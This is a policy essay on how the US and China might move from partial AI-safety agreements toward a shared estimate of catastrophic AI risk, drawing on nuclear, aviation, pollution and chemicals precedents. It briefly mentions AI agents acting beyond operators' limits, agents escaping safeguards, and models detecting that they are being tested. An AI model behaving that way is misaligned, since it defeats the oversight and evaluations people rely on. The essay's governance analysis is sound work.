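| Gomez and colleagues | Data and definitions | Triggers |
| Yuyuan Tantian | Definitions and grades of major risk | Rules on what to report, how fast and in what detail; a voice for more countries |
| Elmgren and Koh | A narrow, voluntary channel | Wider scope or more members, as conditions allow |
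| Godek and Elmgren | A standing dialogue, with shared definitions first on its list | Routine exchanges, notification procedures and reviews |
| Asia Society | Cyber and biosecurity misuse | Possibly loss of control and AI that improves itself, in a process of at least one to two years |

Yuyuan Tantian goes further than Elmgren and Koh by proposing that there be some way of dealing with a side that fails to notify. If notification were a binding duty, Washington could more safely assume that no message meant no known incident. But a binding duty would also give each government a reason to keep the list of reportable events very short.

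Chinese scholars have made related suggestions. Tsinghua CISS would organise the dialogue around the three categories in the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. These would make a decent agenda, but they are too broad to define which incidents should trigger use of the channel, since "misuse" covers both a fraudulent email and an engineered pandemic. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University puts reciprocity first, including exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation methods.

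Other proposals go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines for acts such as model theft and AI-enabled cyber operations. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers both too ambitious for the next phase. That seems right for now, since the official texts don't yet commit either side to phoning the other.

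### What each step needs and reveals

The four partial steps differ in what they require, what they give away to a rival and how soon they help.

| Step | What it needs first | What it reveals to a rival | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | A list of difficult cases | Little, beyond which events a state would rather not discuss | Weeks for a few working definitions; years for a full glossary |
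| Incident format | Working definitions, and developers who detect and report incidents | Weak safeguards, and how good the state is at noticing failures | At the first shared case; years before the records support a rate |
| Capability levels | Agreed tests, and evaluators with some authority | What a state's best models can do and how it tests them | Months for comparing test methods; probably years for common ratings |
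| Disclosure template | A national estimate for a defined event | Intelligence, fears and gaps in defences | Immediately for a state's own analysts; later between rivals |

Agreeing on terms requires little of states on every count, which is the best practical argument for starting there. Agreeing on capability levels looks harder than it did a year ago. According to the Asia Society, an American executive order of June 2026 directs security agencies to measure models' cyber abilities against a classified benchmark. American officials can't easily agree on a common scale with Beijing if their own scale is secret. The two sides could still compare simpler matters, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task, which would fit the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described.

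### Which steps really depend on each other

A warning reaches the other government only if several things go right in turn:

chance a warning gets through = chance someone detects the incident × chance officials recognise that it qualifies × chance they send a warning × chance the other side answers

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did. Suppose these are 0.5 for detection, 0.6 for recognition, and 0.9 for each of the remaining two steps. The product is about 0.24, so about three in four warnings never arrive. Better definitions might raise recognition to 0.9, which would lift the product to about 0.36. Better monitoring that raised detection to 0.75 would have the same effect. The order of the steps therefore doesn't determine which to improve first, and governments should start with whichever factor is easiest to raise.

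The exception is when a factor is zero. A definition of escape achieves nothing if no developer monitors its agents, and neither monitoring nor definitions help if Beijing doesn't answer calls, as in 1999 and 2001. A step is strictly necessary only if some factor would be zero without it. By that test, governments need some detection, a working line and a rough idea of what to report. They don't need a complete taxonomy, because officials on both sides would recognise the theft of a leading model's weights without one.

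Risk estimates have stricter requirements than warnings. Two states can't compare incident counts or yearly rates until each knows which events, catastrophe and period the other means, so they have to agree on those terms first.

Much of the other work can run in parallel. Incident reports don't have to wait for capability levels. If a report records the exact version of the model, and somebody has kept that model, evaluators can assign a level later. Each state can also fill in a disclosure template privately while diplomats argue about terms, and this might show the diplomats which terms are worth arguing about.

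A delay in agreeing on definitions is also much easier to repair than a delay in preserving records. If the two governments adopt a poor definition of "loss of control" this winter and a better one in 2028, analysts can reclassify the old cases, but not those from a developer that deleted its logs after 90 days. An early agreement to preserve records of serious incidents and near misses would therefore be worth more than its modest cost suggests, and neither government would have to show the other anything yet.

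## What followed partial agreements in nuclear safety, aviation, air pollution and chemicals

After reaching partial agreements on aviation and air pollution, states adopted common numbers. In nuclear safety, they kept separate national numbers. In chemicals, they still share test data, but each state makes its own decisions.

Some of these numbers are targets, the level of risk people will accept, and others are estimates of how much risk there is. States A and B lack a shared estimate, so a precedent in which governments agreed only on a target is less encouraging for them than it seems.

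### Nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators started by sharing incident reports. In the early 1980s the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and then the IAEA set up a system through which regulators tell one another about unusual events and what they learned from them. The public can't read the reports. The IAEA published its safety glossary as a book only in 2007, more than twenty years after regulators began exchanging reports.

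In 1990 the two agencies convened experts to create the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. According to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009), the scale is meant to communicate how serious events are for safety. The IAEA describes it as logarithmic, with each of its seven levels about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Officials rate an event by the harm to people and the environment, the damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and how far the plant's layers of safeguards failed.

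Each state rates its own events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. Almost 80 states have a national officer for the scale, and the IAEA encourages them to share information on any event at level 2 or above. The United States doesn't require plant operators to use the scale, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, but the commission sends the IAEA its own ratings of the more serious events.

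On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake and tsunami, Japan's regulator gave the Fukushima accident a provisional rating of level 4. Three days later the head of the French regulator publicly put it at about level 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the top level, on 12 April, once officials had estimated how much radioactive material had escaped, much of it in the first week. The rules allowed this. JAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale* notes that states may issue a provisional rating while details are missing and explain the differences later. But anyone who relied on the official level in March would have badly underestimated the accident.

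Two Japanese bodies estimated the Fukushima release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands, so they agreed on the level even though their estimates differed by a factor of 1.7. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million terabecquerels, roughly ten times as much as Fukushima, but is also rated level 7 because that is the highest level. The OECD's top category for AI events, "disaster", likewise doesn't separate events of very different sizes.

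Regulators got accident probabilities from models of individual plants, not from the scale, and they had targets for those probabilities before the scale existed. The NRC proposed in 1982 that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core should stay below one in 10,000 a year, and an IAEA advisory group recommended similar figures in 1988, according to slides by Proske of Bern University of Applied Sciences.

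National targets still differ widely. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares them using a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical bodies.

| State | Core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 10⁻⁴ | Objective |
| China, South Korea | 10⁻⁴ for existing plants, 10⁻⁵ for new ones | Objectives |
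| Finland | 10⁻⁵ | Objective for existing plants, limit for new ones |
| France | 10⁻⁵ for new plants | Limit; existing plants only have to narrow the gap |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ | Limit for all plants |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain | None from the regulator | – |

The American and Dutch figures differ by a factor of 100, as do the estimates of States A and B. Even identical figures may not mean the same thing, because one of the French objectives leaves out hazards such as earthquakes, and states define a "large release" of radioactive material differently. Some define it by the quantity of caesium released, and others by whether people would have to move away for a long time.

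The targets are also stricter than the historical record. The best-known accidents severely damaged the cores of five power reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which is higher than every figure in the table. The comparison is rough, because the three Fukushima reactors failed for a common reason and operators have since improved many plants.

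No worldwide treaty makes a core-damage target binding. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is an "incentive Convention", according to its preamble (reproduced in Euratom's *Convention on nuclear safety*). Its members commit to general safety principles and review one another's reports on how they apply them. The IAEA's safety principles bind states only in operations that the agency assists.

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make the convention stricter. It contained no probability either. It would have required states to design new plants to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for years, and to pursue the same aim when improving old ones. The United States opposed the amendment, and opponents argued that it would get stuck in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). Bloomberg's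 *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that Russia also opposed it.

In February 2015 the members instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has much the same aims as the amendment but no legal force. Hans Wanner, then head of the Swiss regulator ENSI, said that parts of the declaration were even more specific than his country's proposal, and that many governments could not have ratified an amendment for domestic reasons. The European Union had put a similar aim into binding law for its member states in 2014, again without a numerical target.

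States have had little need to reconcile their targets, because each state licenses its own reactors. China can build a plant without checking whether it meets the Dutch limit. A strict common limit could also force governments to close old plants or pay for expensive repairs. Regulators who review new reactor designs together tried to bring their approaches closer. MDEP's *Position Paper on Safety Goals* (2011) proposed that operators who miss a target should have to justify the shortfall and might face enforcement. Fifteen years later, Gordon and colleagues still found significant differences between countries.

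### Aviation

In 1951 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted Annex 13, its rules for investigating accidents. The annex defines an accident by its results: death, serious injury, major structural damage or a missing aircraft. The state where the accident happened normally investigates, to prevent another one rather than to assign blame. Compliance is still uneven. According to an Avionews report on airline safety in 2025, Africa accounts for most of the accidents since 2018 that analysts could not classify precisely, in some cases for lack of information.

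With common records and a count of flights, anyone can calculate how often airliners crash. Mid-air collisions over the ocean are too rare for this method, but in the 1960s airlines and pilots needed to know how likely they were. Planes crossed the North Atlantic on parallel tracks 120 nautical miles apart, and in 1964 there was a proposal to reduce the distance to 90. *An Aircraft Collision Model* describes the confrontation that followed between airline owners concerned about cost and pilots concerned about safety.

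ICAO set up a North Atlantic planning group in 1965 to study how far apart aircraft tracks should be. *Considerations on Collision Risk Analysis for Decision Making in the NAT Region* (1981), a position paper from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, credits the group with inventing the Reich model, which estimates the risk of a collision, and the target level of safety, the highest risk the group would accept. The group derived the target from accident statistics, first as a range of 1.5 to 4 accidents per 100 million flying hours and later as 2. Tracks 120 miles apart met the target, but 90 miles was too close. Navigation then improved enough that the spacing fell to 60 miles in October 1980.

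Nobody could have checked this by counting collisions. The FAA put the target at roughly one collision in 150 years and estimated that it would take over 400 years without an accident to be 50% confident of meeting it. That estimate looks too pessimistic, since by the rule of three, 450 years without an accident would give 95% confidence. But reaching 50% confidence would still take about a century without an accident.

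### How aviation turns small errors into a risk

The analysts estimated the risk from smaller errors that they could measure. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) describes a model that treats each aircraft as a box. Two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap in length, width and height at the same moment, so analysts estimate the chance of each overlap and combine the three. They also need to know how often aircraft pass each other. If a plane passes others six times an hour and each pass lasts a minute, it spends a tenth of its time alongside another aircraft.

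Here is a simplified version for planes that fly at the wrong height by mistake. The figures are from CARSAMMA's *An Update to the Summary of the Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* (2005), by the agency that monitors Caribbean and South American airspace. It estimated that a plane met oncoming traffic on its route at a neighbouring height about 0.25 times per flight hour. It put the chance of sideways overlap at 0.0445, and the chance that two planes at the same nominal height overlap vertically at 0.407. If planes spend one millionth of their flying time at the wrong height, then, leaving out some small terms:

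0.25 × 0.0445 × 0.407 × 0.000001 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour

One hour flown at the wrong height in every million flight hours would therefore use up nearly all of today's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Analysts can measure such hours, or at least estimate them from pilot and controller reports, long before anyone dies.

### The agreement on 5 × 10⁻⁹

The current figure comes from a dispute about vertical separation. From 1960, planes above roughly 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically instead of 1,000, because pressure altimeters become less accurate higher up. Several attempts to go back to 1,000 feet failed. According to ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), the main reason was that nobody had a clear method of assessing the risk.

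Fuel prices rose sharply in the 1970s, which gave airlines and governments a strong reason to fit more planes at fuel-efficient heights. Halving the vertical separation between planes flying at 29,000 to 41,000 feet raises the number of available flight levels from 7 to 13. In 1982 the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, Canada and four European states began coordinated studies of the change. The safety targets they derived differed by a factor of ten, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. In 1988 an ICAO panel settled on a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for the risk from height-keeping equipment.

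That figure left out human error. CARSAMMA reports that the panel saw new evidence of pilots and controllers making large height errors, and in 1990 agreed on an overall limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹. ICAO's manual instead credits the North Atlantic group with the overall limit. The limit is one fatal accident per 200 million flight hours, counting only accidents from loss of vertical separation. The North Atlantic became the first region to use the smaller separation in March 1997, 15 years after the studies began and 46 years after Annex 13.

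Rival states now jointly publish risk estimates and compare them with this limit. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) draws on seven monitoring agencies, including China's and an American one that covers much of the Pacific. It puts the vertical risk in 2025 at 1.55 × 10⁻⁹ in Asia, which is below the limit, and 5.67 × 10⁻⁹ in the Pacific, which is slightly above it. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a common estimate of a rare disaster.

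The estimates still depend on honest and complete reporting. South Korea's airspace had one report of a height or route error per 2,092 flight hours, compared with one per 46,259 in South-East Asia. South Korean controllers may work in more difficult airspace, but a 22-fold gap probably reflects differences in reporting too. North Korea reported no errors, which is unsurprising because it had only 319 flight hours. At the regional average rate, that would produce about 0.02 reports.

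Agreeing on a common method doesn't end arguments about it. Around 1980 some members of the North Atlantic group wanted to give certain navigation errors less weight. The FAA objected that this would usually lower the estimated risk without making any flight safer. A similar question has come up again. ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) puts the vertical risk over the North Atlantic at 22 × 10⁻⁹, more than four times the limit, in a year without accidents. Two long errors made up 44% of the total. The group's mathematicians are revising the model so that such outliers count for less. The revision may well be justified, but it could by itself lower the next estimate.

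The airspace also stayed open. At current traffic, the limit corresponds to about one fatal accident in 83 years, and the 2025 estimate to about one in 19 years. The vertical estimate was already 20.3 × 10⁻⁹ in 2023. When an estimate exceeds the limit, governments look for causes, such as poor coordination between control centres, but they don't have to stop flights. States may find it easier to accept a common limit when the consequences of exceeding it are this mild.

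### Air pollution

Governments on both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in 1979. Members promised to reduce pollution gradually and as far as possible, but the convention contained no emission limits. Members also agreed to continue EMEP, a monitoring programme that had started two years earlier.

EMEP gave governments a common set of facts. Stations across Europe measured sulphur in the air and rain, governments reported their emissions, and centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated how much of each country's pollution landed in the others. Under the convention, a government that didn't want to reveal where its emissions came from could instead report the amount crossing its borders. States that want to keep their AI laboratories' failures secret might look for a similar option.

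The first sulphur protocol, in 1985, required every member to cut emissions or cross-border flows by at least 30%. This uniform target was simple, but it ignored how much harm each country's emissions did. Sulphur that falls on thin Scandinavian soil can kill fish in nearby lakes, while limestone can neutralise much more acid.

Scientists dealt with this by estimating critical loads, the amounts of pollution that, as far as anyone knows, an ecosystem can absorb without significant harm. *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Sands and Galizzi, 2012) traces the concept to a 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides. National experts used a shared method to calculate the loads for their own territory, and a centre in the Netherlands combined the results into maps.

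Negotiators then used a computer model called RAINS to set obligations based on the maps. It came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which American, Soviet and other scientific bodies had founded in 1972. RAINS took each country's emissions, used EMEP's results to calculate where the sulphur would fall, compared this with the critical loads and included the cost of cutting emissions. Negotiators could then use it to find the cheapest set of cuts that would achieve a given improvement.

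The negotiators aimed to close about 60% of the gap between actual sulphur deposits and critical loads. If a forest received 20 units a year and could tolerate 5, the gap was 15, and closing 60% of it would cut the deposit to 20 − 0.6 × 15 = 11, still more than twice what the forest could tolerate. According to InforMEA, the negotiators recognised that they would not reach the critical loads in a single step.

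The resulting protocol, signed in Oslo in June 1994, gave each country its own target. Britain had to cut its emissions by 80% from 1980 levels by 2010, while Spain had to cut by 35% by 2000. The model informed these figures, but governments still bargained over them. The protocol took effect in 1998 and has 29 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*. The United States is not a party.

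Obligations based on critical loads came 15 years after the air pollution convention. The loads are common numbers but not probabilities. Because sulphur falls every time it rains, the negotiators never had to agree on how likely an event was, and researchers could check the model against what the monitoring stations collected.

### Chemicals

In 1981 the OECD adopted a rule called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests the safety of a chemical under the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data for their own assessments. National inspectors check the laboratories. A company can therefore test a pesticide on rats once instead of repeating the study for each market. The OECD has estimated the savings at about €300 million a year. Several non-members, including India and Brazil, have joined since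 the late 1990s, but China has not.

The rule covers data and leaves each government to decide what the data mean. In 2003 the European Union decided to withdraw approval for atrazine, a weedkiller, because its concentration in groundwater might exceed 0.1 micrograms per litre. The United States still allows atrazine and permits up to 3 micrograms per litre in drinking water. More toxicity studies would not close this thirtyfold gap, because the EU applies the same limit to every pesticide, however toxic.

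OECD members have shared data on chemicals for forty-five years without reaching a common estimate of the risks, but they never set out to make one. Some common figures do exist, such as the acceptable daily intakes of pesticides that experts convened by the UN's food and health agencies have recommended since the 1960s, though governments may choose their own. That work began long before the OECD rule, so it was not a result of the rule.

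### What distinguishes the cases

| Case | Common number | How often events happen | Exposure | Rivalry | Decision that needed the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | None binding | Very rarely, with more frequent precursors | Reactor-years | Strong, though regulators cooperate | None, since each state licenses its own plants |
| Aviation | Limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹, with regular estimates | Collisions very rarely, height errors often | Flight hours | Cold War rivals took part | How closely planes may fly in shared airspace |
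| Air pollution | Critical loads and national targets | Continuously | Sulphur deposits | Cold War rivals took part | How much each country should cut |
| Chemicals | None from the data agreement | Toxic effects appear routinely in tests | Doses and residues | Mostly commercial | None, since each state regulates its own market |
| AI catastrophe | None | Never so far, with some near misses | Agent hours and users, mostly unpublished | Commercial and military | None yet |

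A common number doesn't seem to require frequent disasters, because aviation got one for collisions, which almost never happen. Aviation did need frequent smaller errors and a reliable way to estimate collision risk from them. Nuclear regulators have something similar in their precursor analysis, and exposure is easy to measure in all four cases. These conditions probably make a common number possible without being enough to produce one.

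Rivalry mattered less than one might expect. The Soviet Union took part in both cases that produced a number, while the chemicals agreement, which began among friendly countries, did not produce one. But data on altimeter errors or a power station's sulphur emissions revealed little about Soviet weapons, whereas a report on how a leading AI model escaped its safeguards could reveal much more about a country's military capabilities.

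The need for a joint decision is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. Planes from different countries have to follow the same separation rules in shared airspace, and states needed figures to divide up sulphur cuts. Nuclear and chemical regulators could each decide separately. The explanation also fits climate inventories, which countries need to compare their emission cuts, and the Basel rules, which gave bank supervisors a common minimum for capital.

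With only four cases, a condition can match the outcomes by chance. If someone assigned four yes-or-no conditions to the cases by tossing coins, at least one would match all four outcomes about 23% of the time (1 − (15/16)⁴). The match deserves some weight mainly because the mechanism is plausible and the participants describe it. In its manual, ICAO attributes the major studies of the 1980s to fuel costs and crowded airspace.

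### The failures nobody writes about

People who look for precedents tend to find successes. Suppose 10 of 100 partial agreements on dangerous technologies led to a common number, and historians wrote about 9 of those successes but only 18 of the 90 failures. A reader would find 27 cases and conclude that a third had succeeded, when the true share was a tenth.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. Since 1987 its members have exchanged annual forms on their high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual disease outbreaks, though many don't submit them. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001. After almost forty years of reporting on a dangerous technology, the members, who include military rivals, still have no common estimate of the chance of a biological attack. The convention may be a closer parallel to AI misuse than anything in aviation.

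The four cases include failures that show what can block progress. Early attempts to reduce the vertical separation between aircraft had accident records but no method for estimating the risk, and they failed. The Swiss amendment failed even though it had a clear text and 77 governments already belonged to the convention. We can't infer from these examples how often partial agreements in general lead to a common number.

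### How far the cases resemble AI

Of the four fields, nuclear safety has the politics most similar to AI's. Accidents can be catastrophic and affect other countries, governments have invested heavily in the industry, and some of the relevant information is secret. But the evidence about nuclear safety is much better, because reactor designs change far more slowly than AI models.

Aviation is the best model for a narrow common estimate. States could start by estimating how often AI agents take significant actions outside their operators' limits, per million hours of agent activity. They could use the American definition of a control incident to decide what to count, and developers already know roughly how much their agents run. States could agree on this rate while disagreeing completely about extinction, much as aviation's limit for vertical separation does not cover engine fires.

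Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from that rate would be the hard part. The chance that a height error ends in a collision depends mostly on the aircraft's size and speed, and Soviet and American engineers had no reason to disagree about that geometry. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that an escaped agent causes mass deaths. The Reich model also deals with accidental errors, whereas a terrorist who learns which safeguard is weakest will attack that one.

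Air pollution resembles AI in that one country's activity can harm another, and the pollution agreements show that rivals can rely on a scientific model neither of them controls. But a government that cut its sulphur emissions often saved its own forests too, and could see sulphur deposits fall from year to year. A government that slows AI development accepts an immediate loss to prevent a catastrophe that might never have happened anyway.

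The chemicals agreement looks like the most achievable precedent, because a similar agreement on AI wouldn't require rivals to agree about risk. Two governments could accept each other's tests of AI models and draw different conclusions, which is close to the mutual recognition that the World Internet Conference proposes. They would need common test guidelines and inspectors both trust. The tests would also go out of date much sooner than rat studies of chemicals do, and some AI models, unlike chemicals, can detect that they are being tested.

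## Whether partial steps lead to a common estimate or replace it

Common numbers followed partial agreements in aviation and air pollution, but that doesn't prove the partial agreements helped produce them. Whether a partial step builds towards a common estimate or substitutes for one depends on whether it makes one more or less likely. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the step, so people tend to judge it by whether a common estimate followed.

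A partial step can make a common estimate more likely and still appear to have replaced it. Suppose the United States and China have a 10% chance of reaching a common estimate by 2040 if they first agree on a format for reporting incidents, and a 4% chance if they don't. Agreeing on the format would more than double the chance, but there would still be a 90% chance of no estimate by 2040. An observer who then saw only the format might well conclude that it had replaced the estimate.

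If the starting chance is 4%, a partial step can lower it by at most four percentage points but could raise it by many more. This is a good argument for small steps, but it assumes that the chance would have stayed low. If an AI-assisted attack killed thousands of people, governments might suddenly be willing to agree on much more, and a weak arrangement already in place could lead them to settle for less.

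Chernobyl gives some idea of what happens then. In 1985 the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that might cross borders. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had turned the idea into a binding convention on early notification. The existing text probably helped them move so fast. They adopted a duty to notify, which was nearly ready, and nobody had prepared a shared estimate of accident probability for them to agree on.

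### The case that small steps build

The argument for building rests on four premises:

1. Partial steps produce the data, contacts and habits that a common estimate needs.
2. They make the next step cheaper.
3. States then take the next step.
4. The steps lead towards a shared probability, and not only towards more rules.

The first premise has the best support. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) explains that monitoring and research under the 1979 air pollution convention helped persuade governments that cuts were necessary. Trust can grow in a similar way, though slowly. The European Court of Human Rights was set up eight years after the 1950 convention that provided for it, decided its first case two years later, and took another eight years to find a violation. By 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year, but AI diplomats can't count on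 having the eighteen years that passed before it first found a violation.

The second premise is the idea behind framework conventions, which are treaties with many members and few firm duties. Governments expect to add duties later through agreements called protocols. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, 2011) describes how this works. The first treaty defines the subject, sets general aims, creates institutions and lays down procedures for adding obligations. It attracts members because it requires little of them. When the science improves, negotiators can go straight to the new obligation because they have already settled membership and decision procedures. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

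By this standard, the US–China texts of September 2026 are less than a framework because they contain no procedure for adopting anything further. The next step may therefore take almost as much effort as the first.

States only sometimes take the next step. In the late 1980s governments set up a voluntary system for exporters of hazardous chemicals and pesticides to get the importing country's informed consent, and in 1998 they made it binding through the Rotterdam Convention. Political declarations about the North Sea also became legal rules. But Bodansky and Diringer, who favour gradual steps, say that this process is not inevitable and that regimes sometimes go backwards. Climate policy has partly gone backwards since they wrote, from Kyoto's binding national targets to the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country choose its own.

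States never took even a first step on nanotechnology, a field with uncertain risks and strong commercial competition. Abbott and colleagues first proposed a convention on it in 2006, and twenty years later there is none. One respondent to the proposal, David Rejeski, wondered whether competitive pressure and government inaction left any room to negotiate.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Regimes usually develop towards stricter or more precise obligations, but a probability is a judgement about the world, which treaty-making alone does not produce. Climate policy has shared estimates, but they came from a separate scientific body. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, four years before the climate convention, and they approve the summaries of its reports line by line. In 2021 they, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, accepted a "likely"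 range of 2.5 to 4°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

The *International AI Safety Report* may deserve more attention than the incident channel from people who want a common estimate of AI risk, because it already has a panel nominated by governments. But an AI panel would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, whereas climate scientists had temperature records and physical models and were estimating a quantity that changes gradually.

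### The case that small steps replace

Critics of small steps start with how states choose agreements. Some scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by how many mistakes they make. An orchestra that stops rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

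"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" measures a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many well-kept treaties are shallow. The SALT II arms agreement, for instance, left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. In the paper's model of a trade deal, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

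For AI, this suggests that states would comply almost perfectly with an agreement to fill in the OECD form's seven mandatory fields, since companies already record most of that information. They would comply less well with an agreement to report how many hours their AI agents run, but that agreement would be worth more.

The theory fits the history of trade well. As governments removed more trade barriers, they also made retaliation against violators easier, most notably by creating the World Trade Organization. The theory fits ozone less well. Downs and colleagues treated the Montreal Protocol as shallow because most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before ratification. But the protocol first required developed countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals, and by 1992 its members had agreed to end production in those countries by 1996. So a treaty can start shallow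 and become deep within five years. The protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out probably helped.

The treaties in their study also differ from a common estimate in that they require states to give something up, such as tariffs or missiles, whereas an estimate requires only honest inputs and a signature. A government's temptation to skew its inputs depends on what follows from the result. If a yearly risk above 0.1% automatically meant a slowdown in AI development, State A would be under great pressure to find a lower number. If it meant only a meeting, as it roughly does over the North Atlantic, State A would have little reason to skew its inputs. This is a reason to agree on an estimate before attaching consequences to it.

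A second worry is that partial steps let governments appear to act while doing little. Abbott and colleagues say one advantage of a framework convention is that it lets states show they take an issue seriously. A critic could object that a government under pressure from voters can point to the convention and stop there. The environmental record gives this objection some support. According to Greenspan Bell's *Getting to Results* (2014), several reviews examined whether the many agreements in force had protected species or reduced pollution, and raised fundamental doubts about the model governments had followed since the 1972 Stockholm conference.

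Critics also expect each partial step to create an organisation with a stake in keeping things as they are. The treaty on trade in endangered species is evidence against this. Its members created a standing committee in 1979, and the committee later claimed the power to recommend trade suspensions against persistent violators, which the treaty doesn't specifically mention. Organisations often try to grow, but they may grow in an unhelpful direction. The staff of an AI incident database would probably ask for more reports before they asked for a risk estimate that might show how little the reports prove.

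### The nudge and carbon-tax experiments

The last premise is that a small measure uses up the attention or willingness that a larger one needs. In 2019 the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on this. They told people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and about a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. In the first three experiments, some people decided only whether to introduce the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the other three, the researchers mainly varied which policy people decided on first.

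| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone or asked first | Support when the nudge was available or came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, mild description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, costs of the tax emphasised | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 2, green-energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 2, retirement-savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 3B, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
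| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Both drops in experiment 1B and the one in experiment 4 could be chance by the usual 5% standard, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent. The retirement nudge made no difference, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. They gave up the tax only when the nudge seemed to address the same problem. Support for the tax also fell among the policy graduates, about half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy.

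In Experiment 4, the researchers also tested a remedy. When they told people how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, while support for the nudge hardly changed.

Later results conflict. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue that individual and systemic measures compete for the limited attention of the public and policymakers. A large survey experiment in Hangzhou, China, found that a scheme to reward low-carbon behaviour and a carbon tax each reduced support for the other. But in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) found no such effect among 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and about 625 other Australians. Participants rated a list made up mostly or entirely of either individual measures or government policies, and their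 support for government action afterwards didn't depend on which list they rated.

The original nudge experiments found the effect when participants chose whether to introduce a small measure before deciding on a large one. Ghasemi and colleagues didn't rerun those experiments, and their participants never faced that first choice. Both sets of results can be right if adopting a small measure reduces support for a large one but merely hearing about it doesn't.

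### Why states may behave differently

The people in these surveys made a hypothetical choice within a few minutes. In a government, different departments can work on an incident format and a risk estimate at the same time, and officials return to the same subject for years. But senior officials have little time, and the American team for the AI talks is small. Voters may also stop asking for more if they think an incident hotline has dealt with the danger.

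A more important difference is that some partial steps are inputs to a risk estimate, whereas a nudge is an alternative to a carbon tax. An incident format with good exposure data would provide information needed for the estimate, and adopting it wouldn't reduce the need for the estimate itself.

Of the four partial steps, capability levels are the most likely to replace a common estimate, because a government can attach rules directly to a level without asking how probable a catastrophe is. AI companies have largely done that. An incident channel could similarly satisfy the public, since it looks like protection. A list of definitions is too dry to reassure anyone worried about AI. A disclosure template is the least likely to replace a common estimate if it requires numbers, because states have to make their own estimates to fill it in, and comparing the forms reveals their disagreement.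 Without numbers, it could easily become a formality.

### Acting without a common estimate

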